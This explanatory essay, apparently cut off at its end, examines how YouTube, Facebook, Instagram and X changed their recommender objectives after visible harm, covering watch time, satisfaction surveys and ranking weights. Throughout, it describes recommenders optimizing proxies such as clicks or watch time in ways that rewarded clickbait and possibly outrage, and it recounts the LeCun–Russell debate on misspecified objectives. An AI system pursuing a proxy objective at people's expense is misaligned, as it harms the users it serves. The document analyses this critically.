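# When platforms changed what their recommender systems optimize after visible harm

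## What a recommender optimizes and what counts as changing it

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. Large platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, so people rarely see items ranked near the bottom. YouTube's homepage, Facebook's News Feed, Instagram's feed and the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) depend on recommenders. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 post that recommendations account for more viewing on the platform than channel subscriptions or search.

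A recommender's objective is the measurable quantity a platform builds it to increase, such as clicks or time spent watching. Several platforms changed their objectives, or worked around them, once the side effects became hard to ignore. YouTube switched from views to watch time in 2012, and Facebook adopted a measure it called "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. How much such a change matters depends on which part of the ranking process it affects.

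### How a platform ranks a feed

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its recommender code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces that code backwards from the user's screen and describes four stages. When a user opens the timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. Models then predict how the user would react to each candidate. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a final stage mixes in advertisements. Instagram's feed works in broadly the same way. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by Meta staff, describes a late ranking stage that scores a few hundred candidates per request.

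The models mostly predict actions: whether this user will like the post, reply to it, share it, hide it or report it. That leaves a list of predictions for every candidate, and the system needs a single number to sort by. This number is the ranking score, and it is usually a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that the user takes a particular action on the post. Each w is the weight given to that action, which can be negative for actions such as reporting.

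Suppose there are only two actions, likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1. The numbers here are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Post B, a quarrel about parking | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Raising the reply weight from 5 to 10 moves the quarrel above the photo. The order changes once the weight passes 6, although the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

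Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish a recommender's predictions, which forecast how a viewer will react, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In the weights that X released in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. A blog walk-through of the newer code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the same figure but adds that a bonus lifts the reply weight to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, so the weight rose for some posts even though the base figure fell. The walk-through also explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for a particular viewer, not counts of likes already received, so users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports have a large weight because they are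 rare, and a tiny probability needs a large weight to make any difference.

Chen and colleagues explain that an automated process at Instagram tunes the weights in live experiments against a few top-level metrics. They describe sessions (the number of times users open the app) and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visits and retention. A platform therefore has objectives at two levels, the score that orders the feed and the metrics it uses to judge that score. If a company rewrites the score but still judges the result by sessions, later tuning would probably pull the weights back toward whatever brings people to the app.

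The weighted sum is best read as a simplified model of YouTube and a fairly literal description of X. Goodrow wrote that YouTube has no set formula because the importance of each signal varies with the viewer. For example, sharing is a weak signal from a person who shares everything, including videos they rate badly. Even Instagram's working version multiplies some groups of terms together.

### Why the target is always a stand-in

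Platforms would presumably like to rank posts by their value to the viewer, but they can't observe that value. They instead use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure, such as watch time. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* connects the use of proxies to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people make it a target.

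The gap between proxy and value shows up in experiments. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people want in the moment with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. The results suggest that people are more likely to choose the first kind and enjoy it more, but afterwards feel that their time was less well spent and are less inclined to use the service again. A system that learns only from clicks misses this later regret. Prediction error also complicates the choice of weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) considers weighting each behaviour by how faithfully it reflects value to the user, and finds that this may not be the best rule when models predict some behaviours much more noisily than others. A behaviour that reflects value well but is hard to predict may deserve less weight than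 a less informative one that is easy to predict.

### Four kinds of change

Platforms describe almost any adjustment as an improvement to "the algorithm", which hides some large differences.

The most thorough change is to replace the main objective, so that the company designs and evaluates the whole system around a different measure. YouTube's switch to watch time is the standard example.

A platform can also keep its general aim but add new signals or change the weights of existing ones, such as by doubling the reply weight in the example above or adding a prediction of how a viewer would answer a satisfaction survey.

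In demotion, by contrast, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) puts a post in an unwanted class, and the platform lowers the post's rank without removing it. If the parking quarrel fell into such a class and the system halved its score from 0.38 to 0.19, the photo would rank first again. But replies would still raise the score of every other quarrel by the full amount, including quarrels the classifier missed.

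Finally there is the temporary override, an emergency setting for an election or a crisis that staff mean to switch off later.

A platform changes what its recommender optimizes only when it adopts a new objective or a new set of signals and weights, because only these change how ordinary posts are scored. Demotion lowers the scores of one class of posts but doesn't change how the rest are ranked against each other. An override may well change the weights temporarily, but the old target returns when the override ends.

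Leaked Facebook documents show how uncapped scores can limit the effect of a demotion. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of The Washington Post's reporting on those documents, the company cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90 percent. The average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no ceiling and could reach a billion. A post with a million points would still have 100,000 after a 90 percent cut, so the penalty did little to the posts that were spreading most.

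Demotion is not a lesser version of changing the objective, because sometimes no available objective would solve the problem. Goodrow pointed out that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. A better measure of satisfaction would, if anything, promote that video to the people who like it.

The boundaries are also unclear. Some of Instagram's demotions are negative terms inside the weighted sum, where they look much like any other signal. And a real change in what is optimized can achieve very little. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure different scoring rules gave to posts linking to low-credibility sources. Changing the weights had little effect on the exposure gap between these posts and others,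 and sometimes widened it. They explain that in any sum, many predicted likes and retweets can make up for few predicted replies. A rule that held back a post's score until the model also predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce the gap. The study simulates only one platform and judges posts by their source, not by whether their claims are true, but it is a reason not to assume that changing the weights had the intended effect.

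### Trigger, cost and completeness

Three questions apply to each of the changes that platforms have made.

User complaints, the company's own data, press coverage, advertisers or law may prompt a platform to change what its recommender optimizes. Law is the newest of these triggers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. Several triggers often occur together, and a company has an interest in crediting its own research rather than a newspaper's reporting.

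Changing what a recommender optimizes takes little engineering work. At Instagram, a new term in the score is a configuration change that, as Chen and colleagues put it, "ships in hours and reverts as fast". Companies hesitate because the change can reduce views, time spent, sessions and revenue, or the income of creators who depend on the old ranking. A short-run loss may also shrink or reverse as users and creators adapt, so the size of the measured loss depends on when it is measured.

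The hardest question is how complete the correction was. Answering it means establishing whether the named harm fell, who measured it, on which surfaces (homepage, search, short videos and so on) and in which countries, whether the new target produced new harm, and whether the change lasted. Claims that a change lasted deserve some suspicion because engineers can easily undo it. Platforms adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes, and they rarely announce it.

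Most figures on harm come from the companies, and outsiders have little means of checking them. X's published code is about as open as any large platform has been, yet Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Even with better access, it would be hard to tell whether a ranking change had reduced a harm, because the harm can fall for unrelated reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats many of the ills of social media as joint effects of users and algorithms adapting to each other, a process that researchers are not close to being able to observe in full.

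### Do conspicuous failures get fixed?

AI risk researchers have long used recommenders as an example of a machine pursuing a badly specified goal. Others find the same history reassuring. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion between the two sides.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that engineers routinely fix an objective in advance and build a machine to pursue it, whether or not it matches what people value. His examples included social media systems that maximize click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, answered that society needs a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface, and that Facebook had done this. He said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several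 years earlier and had dropped time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. He considered this unremarkable, since early cars had no seat belts either and people correct bad side effects as they emerge.

Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook changed the objective because it was the wrong one, he argued, and by then the system had applied it to billions of people for hours a day. He assumed that the replacement was another fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximizes profit.

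LeCun and Russell hardly disagree about the facts. LeCun's claim is about the capacity to correct harms, while Russell's is about how much damage comes before the correction and what remains after it. In his account of his own employer, LeCun also gives no evidence that the harms fell. Another objection is that companies make the cheap fixes and put off the expensive ones. Richard Mallah, another participant, spoke of strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reaches a similar conclusion about Facebook, whose own research had found that what helped the business was hurting society. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray describes engagement (observed activity such as clicks, viewing time and comments) as still the main basis for selecting content at most, if not all,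 large platforms.

The optimists' case would be strongest if platforms had made expensive corrections promptly and kept them. Late, cheap or short-lived corrections would favour the pessimists. Even a good record would answer only part of the question, because there are no corrections to study for harms that nobody noticed. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, added that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

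### Stray's two cases

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) may be the first careful attempt to treat these episodes as evidence. It draws on public posts, interviews, earnings calls and papers by company staff, and presents Facebook and YouTube as companies that had deliberately moved their objectives toward users' well-being, or something close to it. In both cases, the new measure was a goal for managers and a target for the algorithm.

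Facebook started from research suggesting that passive scrolling can make people feel worse, while interacting with friends can make them feel better. It asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful, and trained a model to predict meaningful interactions. YouTube never talked about well-being, but in 2015 it began surveying viewers on whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations.

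Both companies reported a drop in engagement. Facebook told investors that changes to its video recommendations, along with other quality changes, had reduced time spent by about 5 percent in the fourth quarter of 2017, or about 50 million hours a day. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by half a percent within three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and then increased in the group that received the change. Stray concluded that large corporations will accept lower engagement for social ends, and that the long-run effect on business is not necessarily bad.

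The evidence is a little weaker than that conclusion suggests. YouTube's loss came from demoting a class of videos, so it doesn't show how much YouTube lost by using satisfaction surveys. Facebook's 5 percent figure predates Mark Zuckerberg's January 2018 announcement of the new goal for the News Feed. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) also discloses that Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund.

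But Stray found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to benefit, and no public evaluation of the results. Both measures concerned individuals, and a community can do badly even when each member gets what he or she wants. On the wider dispute, Stray was closer to LeCun, because commercial systems always have people in charge who are free to change the objective, but that did not mean they had changed it enough. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* points out that three years after Facebook adopted its new measure, the leaked Facebook Files still showed many ways in which social media harmed its users' well-being.

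## 2012: YouTube replaces views with watch time

YouTube's move from views to watch time was an early case of a large platform replacing its main objective, and the people behind it have been unusually open about it. Most of the story comes from Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, argued for the change, and has since defended it in interviews, a book chapter, company posts and a courtroom. His accounts agree on the main points, but he is describing his own idea, and outsiders have little evidence to check his accounts against.

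### Rewarding the click

Goodrow recalled in YouTube's 2021 post that the site's first recommendation system, in 2008, ranked videos by popularity and showed the top ones on a single "Trending" page, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos might see only sports and music. Few people watched the recommended videos. Most viewing began with a search or a link on another site.

By 2011 a Google team called Sibyl was using machine learning to build a much stronger system for choosing the videos that appear beside the one a person is watching. In *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*, Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, credit the engineer Jim McFadden with the work. Goodrow told Tandon, in an interview for the magazine Businessworld, that the system's objective was to maximize video views. Views rose a great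 deal after the launch, and the team was very happy because YouTube measured its success by views.

When staff looked at individual visits, some of those with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In Goodrow's example, a user searched for a boxing match. The top result's thumbnail suggested footage of the fight, but the video showed somebody talking about it. The user watched for 30 seconds or a minute, realized that no footage was coming, and tried another video. He went through four of these before he reached the fight. The system recorded five views, where an accurate first result would have produced one.

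People choose a video after seeing only its title and thumbnail, so a model that maximizes clicks will favour videos whose titles and thumbnails are attractive, whether or not they are accurate. Goodrow concluded that the system itself was causing the bad visits, since every misleading video a viewer clicked before finding the fight added to the total it was maximizing. Uploaders had good reason to supply misleading videos because their advertising income depended on views. Goodrow compared machine learning to a rocket booster, which moves a product much faster in whatever direction the engineers point it.

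In his telling, then, the trigger was the company's own viewing data. He mentions no press campaign, advertiser boycott or regulator.

### From memo to launch

In September 2011, Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He wrote that, all other things being equal, the goal should be to increase the time people spent watching videos.

Goodrow recalls in *Stretch* that many people at Google thought the switch to watch time was close to heresy. Google Search was meant to send people off the site to the best destination as quickly as possible, and he wanted YouTube to do the reverse. He also expected the change to reduce views, which both users and creators considered the critical number. It would also cost YouTube money, at least at first, because the site then showed advertisements only before a video started, so fewer starts meant fewer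 advertisements.

After six months of argument, YouTube launched a new ranking on 15 March 2012 for the related videos beside the player and the recommended videos on the homepage. A week earlier, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, it had told creators that the existing system chose videos by the number of clicks they received. It compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Time watched would now be the main signal, although clicks would still count.

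In a post to creators dated 6 September, YouTube (2012) explained more fully why it now favoured watch time. The company admitted that it had designed its earlier discovery features "to drive views", and that these had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with cleavage in their thumbnails, rather than videos that kept viewers engaged.

The September post also specified that YouTube wanted suggestions to increase the total time a viewer spent on the site, counting later videos as well as the next one. Some creators had already misread the target and shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire, because the target was how much a video contributed to a longer visit.

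In October YouTube began to rank videos with more time watched higher in search results too. It reported that experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching", and it gave creators new figures on time watched.

### A fifth of all views

YouTube made the change knowing that views would fall, and they fell by about 20 percent in a single day. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) includes a chart of the drop and quotes Goodrow's recollection that "everybody was going to have a heart attack". YouTube's last published count, also from 2012, was 4 billion views a day, so a 20 percent drop would be about 800 million views.

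Some creators lost much of their income. Several called YouTube to say that something was broken. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos, could no longer pay his mortgage and would have to go back to work. Goodrow felt bad, but he also thought the man's videos were misleading. Goodrow does not say how many creators lost money, how much they lost, or how much advertising revenue YouTube gave up.

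Total watch time rose at once, while the number of visitors stayed the same. Tandon reports that the increase was the second largest in YouTube's history, after the one that followed the site's adoption of Google's search system. Business Insider also repeats a trade-press figure that average watch time grew from one minute to four within about a year. That figure looks too high, because with 20 percent fewer views, a fourfold rise in time per view would more than triple total viewing, whereas YouTube claimed growth of about 50 percent a year after 2012.

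The loss of views did not last. Wojcicki and Goodrow write that daily views "soared in parallel" with watch time over the following four years. The advertising loss was probably also temporary, because people who stay longer see more advertisements and a long video has room for one in the middle. Goodrow made both points to Business Insider.

### A correction or a growth plan

This history can be read as YouTube discovering that it was misleading its viewers and accepting a painful loss to stop, or as a company with slowing growth finding a better way to keep people on its site.

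A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had made the change to reduce deceptive clickbait. But YouTube began its September 2012 post by discussing growth, comparing its 4 billion hours of viewing a month with the several hours of television that an average household watched every day. The company wrote that it had "a lot of growing to do" to become "the most important media in more people's lives". It ended by telling creators that longer viewing meant a more engaged audience and more revenue, and that this was the purpose of focusing on watch time.

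YouTube argued that the two aims were the same, since people who watched more must be happier with what they had found. The boxing match fits that argument well, because the viewer wanted footage and a system that rewarded completed viewing was more likely to supply it.

Goodrow's favourite example, which he put to colleagues, was a user who searches for how to tie a bow tie and could be shown either a one-minute video that teaches the knot quickly and precisely, or a ten-minute video that is full of jokes but may leave the viewer still unable to tie it. Staff at Google Search would rank the short video first. Goodrow wanted the long one first, because YouTube's job was "to keep people engaged and hanging out with us". He wrote that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two, than all of a one-minute video.

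The argument depends mostly on the words "by definition". If longer viewing is happier viewing by definition, no evidence could show that watch time was a poor proxy for happiness. Together, the boxing match and bow tie examples suggest that the change was a real correction where deception was the problem, and a growth decision where a longer visit wasn't a more useful one. YouTube accepted an immediate loss of revenue, but this is only weak evidence against the most cynical reading, since the company expected to earn the money back.

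### One billion hours a day

YouTube's next goal strengthens the case that it switched to watch time to drive growth. In November 2012, at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of the company, announced a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

Wojcicki and Goodrow call this a tenfold increase, but it was closer to eightfold based on the 4 billion hours a month in the September post. Mehrotra made the target sound achievable by pointing out that a billion hours was less than 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, describes the target and the comparison in much the same way.

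Goodrow writes that once the goal was in place, his colleagues never did anything without measuring its effect on watch time. If a change might slow progress, they estimated by how much and reached agreement before going ahead. His name appeared next to the goal at every weekly staff meeting, and he had promised to resign if YouTube missed it. According to Fortune, the company's main metrics also influence how it pays its staff.

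Wojcicki inherited the goal in February 2014, when YouTube was nearly a third of the way through the period and behind schedule. She describes it as "a religion" within the company and says she feared it could do harm if nobody managed it properly. She kept it anyway, though she could have returned to views or chosen a revenue target. In 2016 engineers found about 150 small improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent. Even at that size, 150 improvements would compound to about 35 percent. YouTube reached a billion hours a day in October 2016, and Goodrow announced it in *You know what's cool?* the following February.

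In February 2026, Goodrow had to defend the goal before a jury in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six was suing Google and Meta over harm to her mental health. According to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*, Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose was to give people the most value. That is hard to reconcile with his own email from the 2012 to 2016 period, or with a company goal measured in hours. It may describe the later system more accurately, because YouTube began adding satisfaction surveys in 2015. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that in March the jurors found both companies liable and awarded $6 million. The plaintiff's lawyer had also attacked autoplay and other features, so the verdict doesn't isolate the effect of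 the watch-time objective.

### Ranking by expected watch time

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube had to predict how long each viewer would watch them. It didn't publish how the 2012 system made that prediction. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) gives the best public description, but of a later system that came into use in 2015. In that system, one neural network narrows YouTube's whole collection to a few hundred candidates for each viewer, and a second ranks them, generally by a simple function of expected watch time per impression. An impression is counted each time a video is shown to a user, whether or not the user clicks.

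The method is an adaptation of logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting whether something will happen. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. YouTube's engineers changed how much each example counts in training. An unclicked impression counts once. A clicked impression counts as many times as the number of seconds the user then watched, so a four-minute view counts 240 times. The odds that the model learns are then:

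odds = total seconds watched ÷ number of unclicked impressions

This is close to the average watch time per impression, but the divisor is slightly too small because it leaves out the impressions that led to a click. Write N for the number of impressions, S for the total seconds watched and p for the share of impressions that users clicked. Then:

odds = S ÷ (N × (1 − p)) = (S ÷ N) × 1 ÷ (1 − p)

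YouTube wants to estimate S ÷ N, the average watch time per impression. When p is small, 1 ÷ (1 − p) is close to 1, so the odds are a good estimate of S ÷ N. The network outputs the logarithm of the odds, and the system applies the exponential function to convert this to an approximate watch time in seconds.

Suppose that YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Video A, misleading thumbnail | Video B, accurate thumbnail |
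|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 20% | 5% |
| Clicks | 200 | 50 |
| Seconds watched per click | 20 | 240 |
| Total seconds watched | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Unclicked impressions | 800 | 950 |
| Learned odds | 5 | 12.6 |
| True seconds per impression | 4 | 12 |

Ranking by clicks puts video A ahead of video B by four to one, while ranking by expected watch time puts B far ahead, even though three-quarters of the people who would click on A ignore B.

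The approximation overstates A's watch time by 25 percent and B's by about 5 percent, because the error grows with the click rate. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives the formula in full and tests it on simulated data. The estimate was almost exactly right at a click rate of 0.1 percent, but at 50 percent it was 12.6 seconds when the true average was 6.3.

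Clicks also remain part of the objective. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the time watched after it, so a thumbnail that doubles the click rate doubles the score if people stay as long as before. If video A held its viewers for 60 seconds instead of 20, both videos would bring in 12 seconds per impression, but A's odds would rise to 15 and it would outrank B. The user in Goodrow's boxing story watched each decoy for 30 seconds to a minute. A deceptive video does badly under this formula if people leave at once, but it can still outrank others if it keeps them watching for a minute.

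The 2012 system also tried to count what viewers watched during the rest of the visit, which may have helped. A decoy's score would have fallen if a disappointed viewer left YouTube, but it might have risen if the viewer stayed and watched three more decoys.

### Where clickbait survived

YouTube's change seems to have reduced the specific harm it targeted. Goodrow told Tandon that most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. The creators' phone calls are also decent evidence, since people who made such videos had no reason to invent their losses. But YouTube gave no count of misleading videos before and after the change, and no outsider measured them.

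The switch to watch time worked best against clickbait that viewers abandoned. During the push for a billion hours, YouTube still had to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. Stray later treated this demotion as evidence of corporate restraint. Goodrow says the demotion reduced clickbait, which means plenty of it had survived the switch.

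In *Clickbait Works!*, Wilson used data that YouTube opened to creators in 2018 and found that click-through rate was by far the most important predictor of whether a new video got views from the recommender. The result is weaker than the title suggests, because a video's views are its impressions multiplied by its click rate, so part of the relationship is arithmetic. A high click rate also doesn't prove that the thumbnail was deceptive. Still, creators were right to think that a tempting thumbnail mattered six years after YouTube had stopped ranking by clicks alone.

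Watch time can also undervalue a video for answering a question quickly, a problem that views did not have. YouTube assured creators in March 2012 that it made no difference whether their videos lasted a minute or an hour. But a viewer can spend at most a minute on one showing of the one-minute bow-tie lesson. Unless that lesson leads to more viewing afterwards, the ten-minute version does better once people watch just over a tenth of it.

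YouTube did not go back to maximizing views, despite some pressure to do so. By 2015 Facebook was advertising 4 billion video views a day and counting anything over three seconds as a view. YouTube had published no view count since 2012, and Goodrow seemed frustrated that the press kept comparing the two companies by views. But YouTube became less confident in watch time. Goodrow had treated viewer happiness as following from watch time by definition. Seven years later, Wojcicki pointed out in *Stretch* that two ten-minute videos produce the same watch time, and asked which of them makes the viewer happier.

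### Did watch time reward outrage?

The more serious charge against watch time is that it replaced one kind of bad video with a worse kind. The formula doesn't account for why people keep watching, so a calm documentary and an enraging conspiracy video get the same score if they have the same click rate and people watch each for ten minutes.

*YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg News investigation published in the Daily Herald, draws on interviews with more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. The reporters concluded that "Outrage equals attention" had emerged as a formula during the company's race to a billion hours of watch time a day. Brittan Heller, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, told them that people on the political fringes had easily exploited it because they knew that more outrageous videos got more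 views, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. Some engineers called the problem "bad virality". A former senior manager said that staff had been so absorbed in hitting their goals that they might never have looked up from them. In 2016, the company rejected a proposal to stop recommending videos that nearly broke its rules.

The investigation's most concrete evidence is an experiment from early 2018, in which a YouTube employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical category. By engagement, the category ranked with music, sports and gaming among the most popular on the site. Two people described the experiment to Bloomberg, but a person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing it.

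YouTube denied the charge. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Goodrow wrote in his 2021 post that the company had seen no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average than other content. He noted that far more uploaded videos claim the Earth is flat than claim it is round, but that the average flat-Earth video gets far fewer views.

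The employee's experiment and the company's denial could both be accurate. YouTube's claim is about the average video, while the experiment measured the total for a whole category, which can be large because the category contains many uploads or a few enormous hits. An average is also a poor measure of a personalized system. Goodrow wrote that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, but a recommender is built to find the few people who will watch a given video. His figures are hard to interpret because by 2021 YouTube had been demoting borderline content for two years, which would have lowered its views however engaging it was.

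Goodrow also argued that YouTube had no financial reason to promote such videos, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. That is a fair point about the company's interests, but it is less convincing about the recommender during the years when YouTube was pursuing its billion-hour goal, because an hour of viewing counted toward the goal whether or not it carried an advertisement.

The critics' evidence is also limited. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* blames the billion-hour goal for the spread of far-right politics, but it relies heavily on personal accounts, such as an anonymous writer's description in The Guardian of drifting toward the alt-right through suggested videos. These accounts show that the system sometimes recommended extreme material to people who had not gone looking for it, but not how often it did so or whether a system that maximized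 clicks would have done better. The same essay cites research from 2008 and 2009 on jihadist videos on YouTube, so extremists were using the site well before it adopted watch time.

The most useful comparison would be of watch time per impression for extreme and ordinary videos shown to similar viewers before 2019. YouTube has the data, but neither side cites such a comparison. Later studies don't provide it either. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports research that found most users are not shown hateful videos, although the site can strengthen echo chambers for those who already watch them. But the researchers studied YouTube after it changed its recommendations again in 2019, so we can't tell from their findings what the watch-time system promoted in 2016.

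## From 2015: YouTube and other platforms add satisfaction surveys

While critics accused YouTube's watch-time system of promoting outrage, the engineers who ran it came to doubt it because people could spend a whole evening on the site and feel afterwards that they had wasted it. Jim McFadden, the engineer behind much of the 2011 recommendation system, described the problem in a November 2017 Reuters report carried by Arab News. He had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it very good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he had liked it. He feared that many users regarded their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials as a waste.

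Goodrow wrote in YouTube's 2021 post that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have used the site to learn a language or improve his cooking. Watch time did not distinguish the hours he regretted from those he valued.

YouTube therefore began surveying viewers about their satisfaction. It added their answers to its existing signals, clicks and watch time, so this was a smaller change than the one in 2012, when it replaced its main objective.

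### How the survey signal works

YouTube asks a sample of viewers about a video they have watched. In 2017 it was surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version of the question offered five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". By 2021 the company was asking viewers to rate the video from one to five stars, then asking those who gave a high or low rating why, such as whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

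YouTube adds up the time people spent on videos they rated four or five stars and calls the total valued watchtime. Ten minutes on a three-star video count toward watch time but not valued watchtime.

Viewers never rate most of what they watch, so YouTube trains a machine-learning model on the survey answers it has and uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered. To test the model, engineers hold back some of the real answers during training and check how closely its predictions match them. This test is sensible, but it can't measure how well the model predicts the opinions of people who always ignore surveys, because the held-back answers come only from people who filled one in.

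Valued watchtime only partly fixes the problems with watch time. Suppose YouTube surveys viewers of the two bow-tie videos from Goodrow's old argument, and their ratings don't depend on how long they watched. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | One-minute lesson | Ten-minute comic version |
|---|---|---|
| Average seconds watched | 55 | 240 |
| Share of viewers who give four or five stars | 90% | 40% |
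| Valued watchtime per view, in seconds | 49.5 | 96 |

The comic version gets more than four times as much watch time as the lesson and about twice as much valued watchtime. The lesson would get more valued watchtime only if fewer than about 21 percent of viewers rated the comic version highly. Valued watchtime discounts long videos that people dislike, but it is still measured in minutes. YouTube has not published how valued watchtime enters its ranking score, so the system may correct for length in some other way.

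The four-star cutoff causes another difficulty, because people are generous with ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop attended by academics and staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found it hard to get any answer other than four or five on a five-point scale. If nearly everyone gives at least four stars, valued watchtime is almost the same as watch time. YouTube was probably trying to avoid this in 2018, when one of its surveys offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

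### Combining satisfaction with engagement

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper by YouTube's own engineers, is the best public account of how the platform uses these answers. It describes the system that chose which videos to suggest to someone already watching one. For each candidate video, the system predicted engagement, such as whether the user would click and how long they would watch, and satisfaction, such as whether the user would like the video, dismiss the recommendation or give a high rating.

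The system combined these predictions into one score by what the engineers call weighted multiplication. They don't print the formula, but a weighted product usually has this form:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

Each p is a prediction, and each w is a weight that engineers set by hand, aiming for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

Suppose a system predicts that a user will watch video A for 10 minutes and video B for 5, with a 0.2 chance of a high rating for A and 0.5 for B. It scores each video by raising each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If both weights are 1, B ranks higher, with a score of 2.5 to A's 2. If engineers cut the satisfaction weight to 0.5, A ranks higher, by about 4.5 to 3.5. The order switches at a satisfaction weight of roughly 0.76. Whether the survey changes what people see therefore depends on this weight,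 which YouTube keeps secret.

Multiplying predictions has one advantage over the weighted sums that X uses. A prediction close to zero pulls down the whole score, so a long predicted viewing time can't easily make up for a prediction that people will hate the video. In Li and Gao's simulation of X, weighted sums allowed this kind of compensation.

Most of Zhao and colleagues' paper is about making the predictions more accurate. A single neural network that predicts both clicks and ratings may predict both poorly if they are only weakly related. The engineers therefore split part of the network into several sub-networks, called experts, and had the network learn a separate mixture of them for each prediction. In a live test on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and survey ratings by 3.07 percent over the baseline. A conventional network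 using the same amount of computation raised them by 0.1 and 1.89 percent.

The test shows that better predictions can improve engagement and satisfaction at once, at least when engineers have tuned the weights with both in mind. It doesn't show what YouTube gives up when it puts more weight on satisfaction, because both versions were already built to predict satisfaction. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cited the paper in 2022 as evidence that YouTube still put engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper describes a trade-off between the two, but not how YouTube balanced them.

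### Dating the change

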